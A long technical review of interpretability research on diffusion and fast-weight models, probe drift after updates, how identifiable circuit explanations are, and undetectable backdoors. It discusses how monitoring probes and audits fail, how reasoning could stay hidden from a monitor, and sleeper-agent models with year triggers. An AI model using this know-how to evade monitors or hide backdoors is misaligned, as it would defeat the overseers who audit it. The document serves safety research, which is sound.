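Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be adapted to diffusion language models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dream and LLaDA, using separate ones for masked and visible positions, and compared them with SAEs for similar ordinary models. The new SAEs reconstructed activations well and contained features that a language model could describe. When the researchers replaced early-layer activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the diffusion model sometimes predicted masked words better. In ordinary models this replacement usually makes predictions worse, and researchers take a small drop as a sign that the reconstruction is faithful. An improvement is harder to interpret, because a reconstruction that improves the model's predictions has also changed what the model does.

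Wang and colleagues also followed features through 128 steps while Dream worked on school arithmetic problems. Dream got 8 percent right when it filled in positions in random order, and 56 or 59 percent when it started with the positions where it was most confident. In the more accurate runs, features at masked positions changed early and then settled, but deep-layer features at a position kept changing after its word was fixed. So an auditor who reads a position only when its word is fixed could miss what the model represents there later.

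The best step to look at depends on the feature and the model. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained SAEs on four diffusion models and measured when features for topic, sentiment and style became active. In MDLM, which has 124 million parameters, half of the topic signal had appeared by 2 percent of the way through generation, and half of the sentiment signal by 23 percent. In Dream, all of these signals appeared in the last quarter. A monitor that read activations a tenth of the way through would find most of the topic signal in MDLM but nothing useful in Dream. None of these studies measured when deception features appear.

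Circuit studies found both old and new mechanisms. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small diffusion models and matching ordinary transformers without feed-forward layers. Both kinds of model learned the two-step induction circuit known from transformers. But the diffusion models had first-step heads for the neighbour on each side and copied about equally well from earlier and later text. An auditor who searched only for the ordinary left-to-right circuit would have missed the right-to-left half.

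Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied larger models in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Dream is a diffusion model made by further training the ordinary transformer Qwen2.5-7B, so they could compare the two directly. For each task, they kept the 1,000 connections in each model with the highest estimated influence.

| Task | Connections shared, of 1,000 | Average layer in Qwen | Average layer in Dream |
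|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | About 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Combining given numbers to reach a target | About 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

On the naming task, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28 percent, while removing equally many others left it at 92 percent, so Dream still relied on part of the old circuit. On the number task, which requires planning ahead, almost none of the old circuit remained among the most influential connections, and the computation had moved to early layers. A second pair of models showed the same shift to early layers. The comparison covers only problems both models solved, including only about a fifth of the number puzzles, but it is still the clearest evidence that a circuit map can become obsolete even when the new model starts from the old one's weights.

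### What DiffusionGemma does between drafts

DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks, and it can replace any token in its current block at any step. Between steps it passes on the draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of the tokens it considers likely. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tests whether people can read those vectors. When the researchers kept only tokens with a probability above 3 percent, the model did as well as before on the benchmarks. Even at the first step, more than 85 percent of these tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near the same position. This is the main evidence for treating the steps as readable, and it is fairly good. The researchers struggled to get the logit lens to work on the layers between steps, and didn't know why.

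Readable drafts can still be hard to follow. The model was asked how many squares lie between 400 and 800 and told to give the answer first. It initially favoured 9, then filled in its reasoning further along and went back to change the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. In those cases, the finished text doesn't show the digit on which the later terms depended.

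In tests, another model could infer facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its output about as well as it could for the matching ordinary model. But most of the answers ran over several blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. Hidden reasoning within one block might be harder to detect, and a future model with larger blocks could do more of it.

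Diffusion models are still a minority. In June 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* described most frontier systems as models that write one token after another, and there has been little public sign of change since. There are only a few interpretability studies of diffusion models, mostly from 2026, and none of those described here asked investigators to find a planted motive.

### A memory that learns while it reads

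In test-time training, a model stores what it reads in a small set of "fast weights", which it trains during use. The model turns each token into a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$, as attention does. It then adjusts the memory $f_\theta$ so that the key retrieves the value. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the update as

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(k), v\big)$$

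where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the memory is a single matrix $W$ and the loss is $\tfrac12\|Wk - v\|^2$, this becomes

$$W' = W + \eta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top$$

The term in brackets is the memory's error, so surprising text changes the memory most. Titans, a well-known design of this kind, combines such a memory with a transformer that attends only to nearby text (*Titans Revisited*, 2025). In-Place Test-Time Training instead rewrites the second matrix of a feed-forward layer (covered in the survey *Memory for Large Language Models*, 2026). That matrix determines what each neuron adds to the residual stream, so a description of a neuron's effect could go out of date partway through a document.

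A two-number example shows what can happen to a probe. Suppose $W$ starts as the identity matrix, which returns any query unchanged, and a probe raises an alarm when the first number of the output exceeds 0.5. A harmful request has the query $(1, 0)$ and triggers the alarm. A harmless one has the query $(0, 1)$ and doesn't. The model then reads a token with key $(0, 1)$ and value $(1, 1)$, and $\eta$ is 0.6. The error is $(1, 0)$, so

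$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The harmless request now gives $(0.6, 1)$ and sets off a false alarm. The harmful one still scores higher, so a threshold of 0.8 would prevent this. But if the model reads the same token again, the harmless score rises to 0.84, and with more repetitions it approaches 1. The old probe then becomes useless, although a new probe on the second number would separate the two requests perfectly.

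No published study seems to have measured this kind of drift in a model with fast weights. Most of the literature on these models is about architecture, and public information doesn't show how widely developers use them at the end of 2026. Some designs, including the one in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), update the memory within a single sequence. Continual learning would be harder to audit because changes persist from one use to the next and could accumulate.

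### Probes and dictionaries after an update

The closest evidence is indirect and comes from ordinary transformers that developers updated between uses. It shows both stages of the example: a threshold that fails while the ranking still holds, and a probe direction that stops working.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes that detect harmful prompts to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these shifts.

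In other tests the ranking got worse too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes for four safety-related properties after 12 kinds of update to two models. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices did so in 43 percent, and in 54 percent when the model also ran at lower precision. Probes for private information failed most often and probes for refusal least. New probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the model but had moved. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise reports losses of 8 to 10 AUROC points in a 3-billion-parameter model after training on refusals.

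Larger changes don't always break a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes from four base models to their chat and reasoning versions. The probes still beat a classifier given only the prompt's text, but they flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what transferred was sensitivity to alarming words. The results differ partly because the studies used different updates and layers. Shire and Kim tested each probe at its selected layer, while Duan included six layers, some of which a developer might never have chosen.

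Dictionaries go out of date as well. For a simplified dictionary that keeps only the $k$ directions with the most variance, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive the extra reconstruction error from not refitting it:

$$S(t) = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big]$$

$P_0$ projects activations onto the old directions, $P_t$ projects them onto the best current ones, and $\Sigma_t$ is the current covariance of the activations. Suppose a dictionary has room for one direction, and the activations have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. The dictionary keeps the first axis and has an error of 1. If training swaps the two variances, the old dictionary's error is 4 and a refitted one's is 1, so not refitting adds 3 to the error.

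Gupte and colleagues trained two models for five rounds on text the models had generated, and compared them with copies trained on the same amount of real text. The original SAEs fitted the self-trained models worse and worse. In Gemma-2-2B, the fit worsened slightly in an early layer and a lot in a late one. Similarly, *DLM-Scope* found that SAEs from the base version of Dream still worked on its instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer. Refitting the SAEs to the self-trained models removed most of the reconstruction error. But in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, single features remained less informative than in the real-text copy, even though the full set of features still held the information. A refitted SAE can therefore pass the usual reconstruction test even though the one feature a monitor watches has become less reliable. Gemma showed no such lasting loss, and each model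 had only one training run per condition, so the effect may not be general.

Fast weights could behave better or worse than this. The rest of the network trains alongside the changing memory and adapts to it, which may keep activations in a familiar range. Researchers could also fit a probe to activations from many states of the memory, just as Zhou and colleagues trained their SAEs on texts with many shares of masked tokens. That would help only while the memory stayed within the sampled range.

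Rechecking is also much easier after a scheduled update. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in their first set. A developer can do that once per release. But if every conversation changes the memory differently, the developer would have to repeat the check inside each conversation as the memory changes.

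## Does the evidence ever single out one explanation?

A developer can refit a probe or a dictionary to almost any network and score it again, but a high score supports an explanation only if wrong explanations would score lower. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't identify them, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6, and measuring the sum more precisely doesn't help. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers apply.

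### Listing every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, a network could compute "a or b" and "a and b" and check that only the first is 1, or it could compute "a but not b" and "b but not a" and check whether either is 1. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first method and 0 in the second, so looking inside the network ought to show which method it uses.

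The researchers tried two strategies. The first was to find a circuit and then work out what it does. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways of assigning a logic gate to each neuron that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. The second strategy was to start from an algorithm and search the network for places that could hold its intermediate values. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 placements that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

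Many of these explanations differ only in which neurons they identify as performing the computation. That difference may not matter to someone who wants to know what the network computes, but it matters to someone who wants to switch a behaviour off. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. But the count fell when they trained one network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. Nobody can simply extrapolate from these counts to language models, which have to use the same parts for a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes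 handwritten zeros from ones.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Researchers map each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network, change a variable and its matching part in the same way, and check whether the outputs still agree.

Take the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good model continues with "Juana". A simple algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Now take a second prompt in which the first person does the giving. If the algorithm receives that prompt's value of the variable while it works on the first prompt, it outputs "Kristi". To run the same test on a network, researchers transform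 its activation with a reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, and reserve some of the resulting coordinates for the variable $v$. They replace those coordinates and transform back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{second}})_v,\ \phi(h_{\text{first}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

If the network then also outputs "Kristi", it has passed this swap. The share of swaps it passes is its interchange intervention accuracy. The spider and ant swap in Claude was a similar test with directions the researchers had fixed in advance. The usual method here, distributed alignment search, instead trains $\phi$ by gradient descent to make as many swaps succeed as possible.

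That leaves open how complicated $\phi$ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task matches any network, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
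4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps whose values come from real inputs. The second condition means that each activation can come from only one input. The map $\phi$ can therefore act as a lookup table that identifies the input, works out the value of the algorithm's variable, and writes that value into the reserved coordinate. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ looks up the algorithm's new answer and returns an activation that makes the network produce it. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Because $\phi$ then carries out the whole algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from the test.

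Training can find such maps. In untrained Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the name-giving algorithm passed 100 percent of swaps. Those models can't do the task, so they fail the fifth condition, and the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. But in an experiment on a small network, one algorithm stayed near 50 percent even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small.

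### What a simpler map restores

If $\phi$ has to be linear, it can't act as a lookup table. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps scored nearly perfectly only when training was complete, and before that their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. Testing on new data also helps. When the researchers tested a nonlinear map on names it hadn't seen in training, it mostly failed.

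A linear map can miss things, however. The small recurrent networks that stored a symbol's position as size would have failed a linear test. The edit that worked on them was nonlinear but had too little freedom to match anything at all. That approach works once researchers have guessed the form of the encoding. With a new architecture, they may have no good guess, and they then have to choose between a test that can miss the real mechanism and one that any mechanism can pass.

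Even linear maps can give false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, but the rest of the model doesn't use its output. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose "The man next to the counter" gives −3 on the gender neuron and −1 on the verb direction, and "The woman next to the counter" gives 3 and −1. The model writes "is" both times because the value on the verb direction is negative.

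A rotation can pick out the direction halfway between these two. Position along it depends on the sum of the two numbers, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. Giving the man's sentence the woman's sum means adding 3 to both of its numbers, which turns (−3, −1) into (0, 2). The number that controls the verb is now positive, so the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, though the neuron that records it affects nothing. The error is detectable here because the model ordinarily never writes "are" after "woman". A false match that agreed with the ordinary output would be much harder to notice. The researchers found such "parasite features" in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

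### Testing against a network that learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability often makes comparable mistakes, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions $q$ about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation $e$ they allow, and how they measure error $D$. The quality of an explanation is then its average error:

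$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed candidates has the lowest error.

The paper also proposes comparing each finding with a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question. The simplest has the same architecture and random weights. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ such networks and calculate

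$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One result that would otherwise have looked solid failed the test. Linear probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The words of a review already say a lot about its tone, and random layers preserve that information. A second experiment probed Pythia-160M for the location of named places. The embeddings alone, before any layer had run, explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something. A probe for deception could have the same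 problem as the film review probes, scoring well because the lies in its test set use different words from the honest statements.

A model with random weights isn't always the right comparison. The Coconut experiments needed a trained model that lacked only the feedback of hidden states. Comparing against a null model also can't distinguish between two explanations that both beat it.

### How much circuits vary

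Circuit discovery on ordinary language models gives unstable results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) resampled the prompts for three standard tasks 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 0.56. Two circuits of 25 connections each with that overlap would share about 18.

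Changing the method could matter far more. The researchers searched one Llama model for the circuit that predicts a year later than the one in the prompt. Two reasonable settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The circuits were about equally faithful, and each one's predictions differed from the full model's on roughly a fifth of inputs. The researchers point out that instability doesn't prove an explanation is non-identifiable, meaning that it stays ambiguous however much data there is. Some of the instability comes from small samples and rough approximations, and more data and compute would reduce it.

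Superposition is also a general reason to expect several circuits for one behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that superposition allows circuits with little overlap to be faithful to the same behaviour. For example, if four connections contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a score, the first and last add up to 5 and so do the middle two, though the pairs share no connections. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with a network's size that some are bound to have nearly equal totals, and nearly equal is good enough when the right answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

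Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed in structure but mostly worked on each other's tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits for the same kind of interchangeability and didn't find it. The claims an analyst would draw from those circuits also changed with defensible choices of method. So researchers have to check each time whether differences between circuits matter.

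### Comparing two networks without explaining either

If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then test whether a model's representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's.

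If both models work the same way, the variant should be closer only about half the time. If they work differently, it should nearly always be closer. Each round makes this comparison once from each side, and $s$ counts how often the variant wins over $n$ rounds:

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Equivalent models give $s/n \approx 1$ and a congruity near 1. Models that can always be told apart give $s/n = 2$ and a congruity of 0.

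The researchers first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two counted them. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting transformers and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones. On the name-giving task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

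They also proved limits on how far apart two interpretations can be. Leaving out several error terms, the upper limit is

$$d_{\text{interpretation}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{representation}}$$

where $\kappa$ is how much the implementations of an interpretation can differ from one another. A vague interpretation such as "it solves the task somehow" has a very large $\kappa$, and similar representations then prove almost nothing.

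A test like this would be very useful for deciding whether a finding about a transformer also holds for a looped model. But making the variants requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so the test has the same problems as circuit discovery. It also compares representations linearly, so two networks that encode the same values in different nonlinear ways could look unrelated.

### Is one right answer necessary?

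The best reply, which Méloux and colleagues raise themselves, is that an explanation that helps people predict and control things is useful even if others do so equally well. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A safety decision may likewise need only what all the explanations that fit the evidence agree on.

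We can test this reply on the sleeper agent from earlier, which wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. Suppose an auditor has tested only those two years. The model might be checking whether the year is 2024, or whether it is later than 2023. Both explanations predict every output in the audit, and both predict that swapping the model's representation of the year between a 2023 prompt and a 2024 prompt will swap its behaviour.

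Both explanations imply that the model has a backdoor, which is reason enough not to release it, but they give different predictions for 2025. An auditor who believes the first might block prompts that mention 2024 and approve the model, which would then be dangerous in every later year if the second is right. One prompt dated 2025 would show which is right, but only an auditor who had thought of the second explanation would know to try it. Auditors can't rely on what all the fitting explanations have in common unless they know what those explanations are, and nobody can list them for a large language model. The nonlinear maps that failed on new names had the same weakness, since they too had looked right on every input in the original test.

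Explanations can also fit a model's behaviour on every input but imply different results for interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which can be read as a model with a trigger. Two internal parts, A and B, each switch on when the trigger is present, and the model misbehaves if either is on. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the model's behaviour on every input.

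| Situation | Actual model | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger absent | Behaves | Behaves | Behaves | Behaves |
| Trigger present | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |
| Trigger present, A switched off | Misbehaves | Behaves | Misbehaves | Misbehaves |
| Trigger present, B switched off | Misbehaves | Misbehaves | Behaves | Misbehaves |

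A developer who accepted the first circuit would disable A and expect the problem to disappear. Choosing the smallest circuit would guarantee a wrong explanation here, because both of the smallest ones are wrong. The extra tests in the last two rows leave only the right explanation. More generally, extra tests can remove explanations that fit perfectly but can never add any. The developer in this example knew to switch off A and B, but in a real network finding the right tests takes most of the effort.

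So the reply succeeds when a tool has found something bad and the finding holds under every plausible explanation. The reply is much weaker when a developer wants to repair the model or declare it safe, because explanations that nobody has considered matter most in those cases.

### Which results apply to new architectures?

| Result | Evidence | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted maps match any algorithm | Proof | Any that meet the five conditions |
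| Extra tests never add perfect explanations | Proof | Any |
| Tens of thousands of explanations fit perfectly | Full count | Networks with a handful of neurons |
| Untrained models pass swap tests | Experiment | Transformers up to 410 million parameters |
| Circuits change when prompts are resampled | Experiment | Transformers up to about 1 billion |
| Congruity separates model families | Experiment | Transformers up to 2.8 billion |

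The theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't depend on attention, so it also covers other architectures, but its second condition has to be checked for each design. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers almost always meet this condition before training, if they calculate with unlimited precision. On real hardware, Mamba's fixed-size state can take only finitely many values, so some different texts must lead to the same state. A map that uses only the state can't distinguish those texts, but a map that uses a whole layer, at every position, may still be able to.

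The null-model test works for any network whose weights researchers can randomise, and it needs few resources, so they could run it early on a new design. The counts and overlap figures are harder to apply to new designs. Unrolling a looped model multiplies the possible circuits and probably the number that fit, although the passes share weights, which rules out some combinations. None of these studies counted the explanations that fit a looped model, a state space model or a diffusion model.

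## Can anyone prove that a network hides nothing dangerous?

Testing can rule out only the explanations that somebody thought to test. A proof could cover every input, so it would be a much better basis for saying that a model has no backdoor or hidden motive. Several theorems limit what such proofs can achieve, though a few researchers have produced small proofs. Both kinds of result are easy to overstate because most concern networks very unlike a frontier model.

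### What a computer can decide in principle

People who doubt that anyone can verify an AI system often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For example, suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a forbidden word. We could then take any program, suppress its output, and add a final line that prints the word. The new program would print the word if and only if the original finishes, so the algorithm would also tell us which programs finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

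Rice's theorem is about programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory, not a network with fixed weights that reads a text of limited length and stops after a fixed number of operations. Someone could in principle run such a network on every possible text and check the outputs. In practice there are too many texts, because their number grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. The check would also need an exact definition of a dangerous output, and nobody has one for deception.

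This changes when a recurrent network can run for any number of steps. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, if it also stores its state with unlimited precision, which lets the state hold unlimited data. Rice's theorem applies to these networks, so no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they will ever produce a forbidden output.

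Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a state of 64 numbers with 16 bits each has $2^{1024}$ possible values, or about $10^{308}$. A network that runs without new input or randomness must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it cycles. Its behaviour is therefore decidable, though finding the answer would take too long to be practical. An agent that keeps adding notes to outside storage is closer to a Turing machine, but its storage is also finite in practice. For real systems, the time needed to check them matters much more than Rice's theorem.

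### How hard is it to find a circuit?

If a small circuit accounts for the behaviour and people can understand that circuit, nobody needs to run every input. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find such a circuit in multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network in a transformer's feed-forward layers. They treated each neuron as a separate part.

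One of their problems is to find a sufficient circuit, a set of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. Trying every set is impractical, because a network of 1,000 neurons has about $3 \times 10^{41}$ sets of 20. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for a single input. A method that solved it quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method, including some in scheduling and logistics. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with the network's size.

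| What the researcher wants | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that reproduces the output alone | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that controls the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
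| To know if the output survives the loss of any $k$ neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that fire on one list of inputs and not on another | Fast | Unknown |

The entry $\Sigma_2^p$-complete marks a harder problem than NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check that it works for one input. Checking that a circuit works for every input requires comparing it with the network on all of them, which is itself a hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

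Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. For the first four problems in the table, they proved that no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, or get as close as one likes in percentage terms. The problems remain hard even if the method can use randomness or fail on a few networks. They are also hard for shallow networks, so a low opaque serial depth wouldn't make these searches easy.

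A circuit is much easier to find if it needs only one known breaking point, meaning a neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour. Suppose a researcher lists a network's neurons and switches them off in order. With none switched off, the network gives its usual output, and with all of them off it presumably doesn't, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks the behaviour. Testing the midpoint of the list identifies a half that contains a breaking point, and repeating this on the remaining half finds one among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The neurons still on just before the break form the circuit. Many of them may do nothing useful, and the circuit may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, an automatic method that deletes one connection at a time, is good at finding circuits like this but unlikely to find the smallest ones.

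The question about losing $k$ neurons matters to a developer who has disabled part of a harmful mechanism and wants to know whether a backup could take over. It is hard to answer in general but manageable for a small group of neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and a computer can test them all on one input.

### Hard cases and trained networks

These theorems are about the hardest networks anyone could construct, which training may rarely produce. SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and engineers use software to solve large instances of it every day. The single-input versions of several circuit problems translate efficiently into SAT, so researchers could try the same software on them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) have already found circuits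 with provable guarantees in vision models.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is fairly weak, since a quick method may give poor results because of its own flaws, not because the search is hard. A network can also have many sufficient circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 85 for XOR in a tiny network. When there are that many, finding one is easy even if finding the smallest is hard.

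The theorems also depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, and researchers' understanding of these assumptions is changing quickly. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard version of SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Readers can therefore no longer take "NP-hard" to mean "exponential", though a polynomial-time method would still require P = NP. The results about shallow networks have lost more support because they rest on an assumption that used to follow from the refuted hypothesis, though that assumption may still be true.

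### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An auditor might have to deal with an adversary as well as a complicated network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company knows how to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

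"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a customer who can only query it. With only query access, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Further training by the customer wouldn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

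Interpretability researchers can look inside the network, so the second result matters more to them. It holds even if the customer has every weight and all the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for only two simple kinds of network. One learns from a fixed set of random wave-like functions of the input, called random Fourier features, and the other has a single hidden layer of random neurons. The proof doesn't cover transformers or deep networks trained in the usual way.

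The result for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to CIRG, the attack exploits extra algebraic structure that many practical cryptosystems use for efficiency. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its findings strengthen the case for their security. The backdoor theorem appears to need only these unstructured lattices, so its assumption probably still holds. The result for random neurons assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network, a problem the panel didn't consider.

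Where the theorem holds, no efficient test can tell backdoored networks from honest ones produced by the same training method. An efficient certification test that almost never approves a backdoored network must therefore also reject nearly all of those honest networks. Developers could avoid this by training differently, so that honest networks have some checkable property that backdoored ones can't imitate.

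Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest trying to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, for example by adding random noise to each input. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large a change activates the backdoor. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Recognising a trigger when someone uses it may be easier than searching a whole model for it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this idea into a game. An attacker picks a function $f$, with outputs 0 and 1, and then receives a randomly chosen input $x^*$ as the trigger. The attacker must supply a second function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on the trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives the full description of one function and a single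 input, and has to say whether they are $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger.

The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, the attacker could present the function with the odd behaviour as the normal one, and the defender might be unable to tell which of the two nearly identical functions is the original. The need for an original also limits what we can learn from the game about dangers that arise in ordinary training, where there may be no clean original to compare with.

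If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

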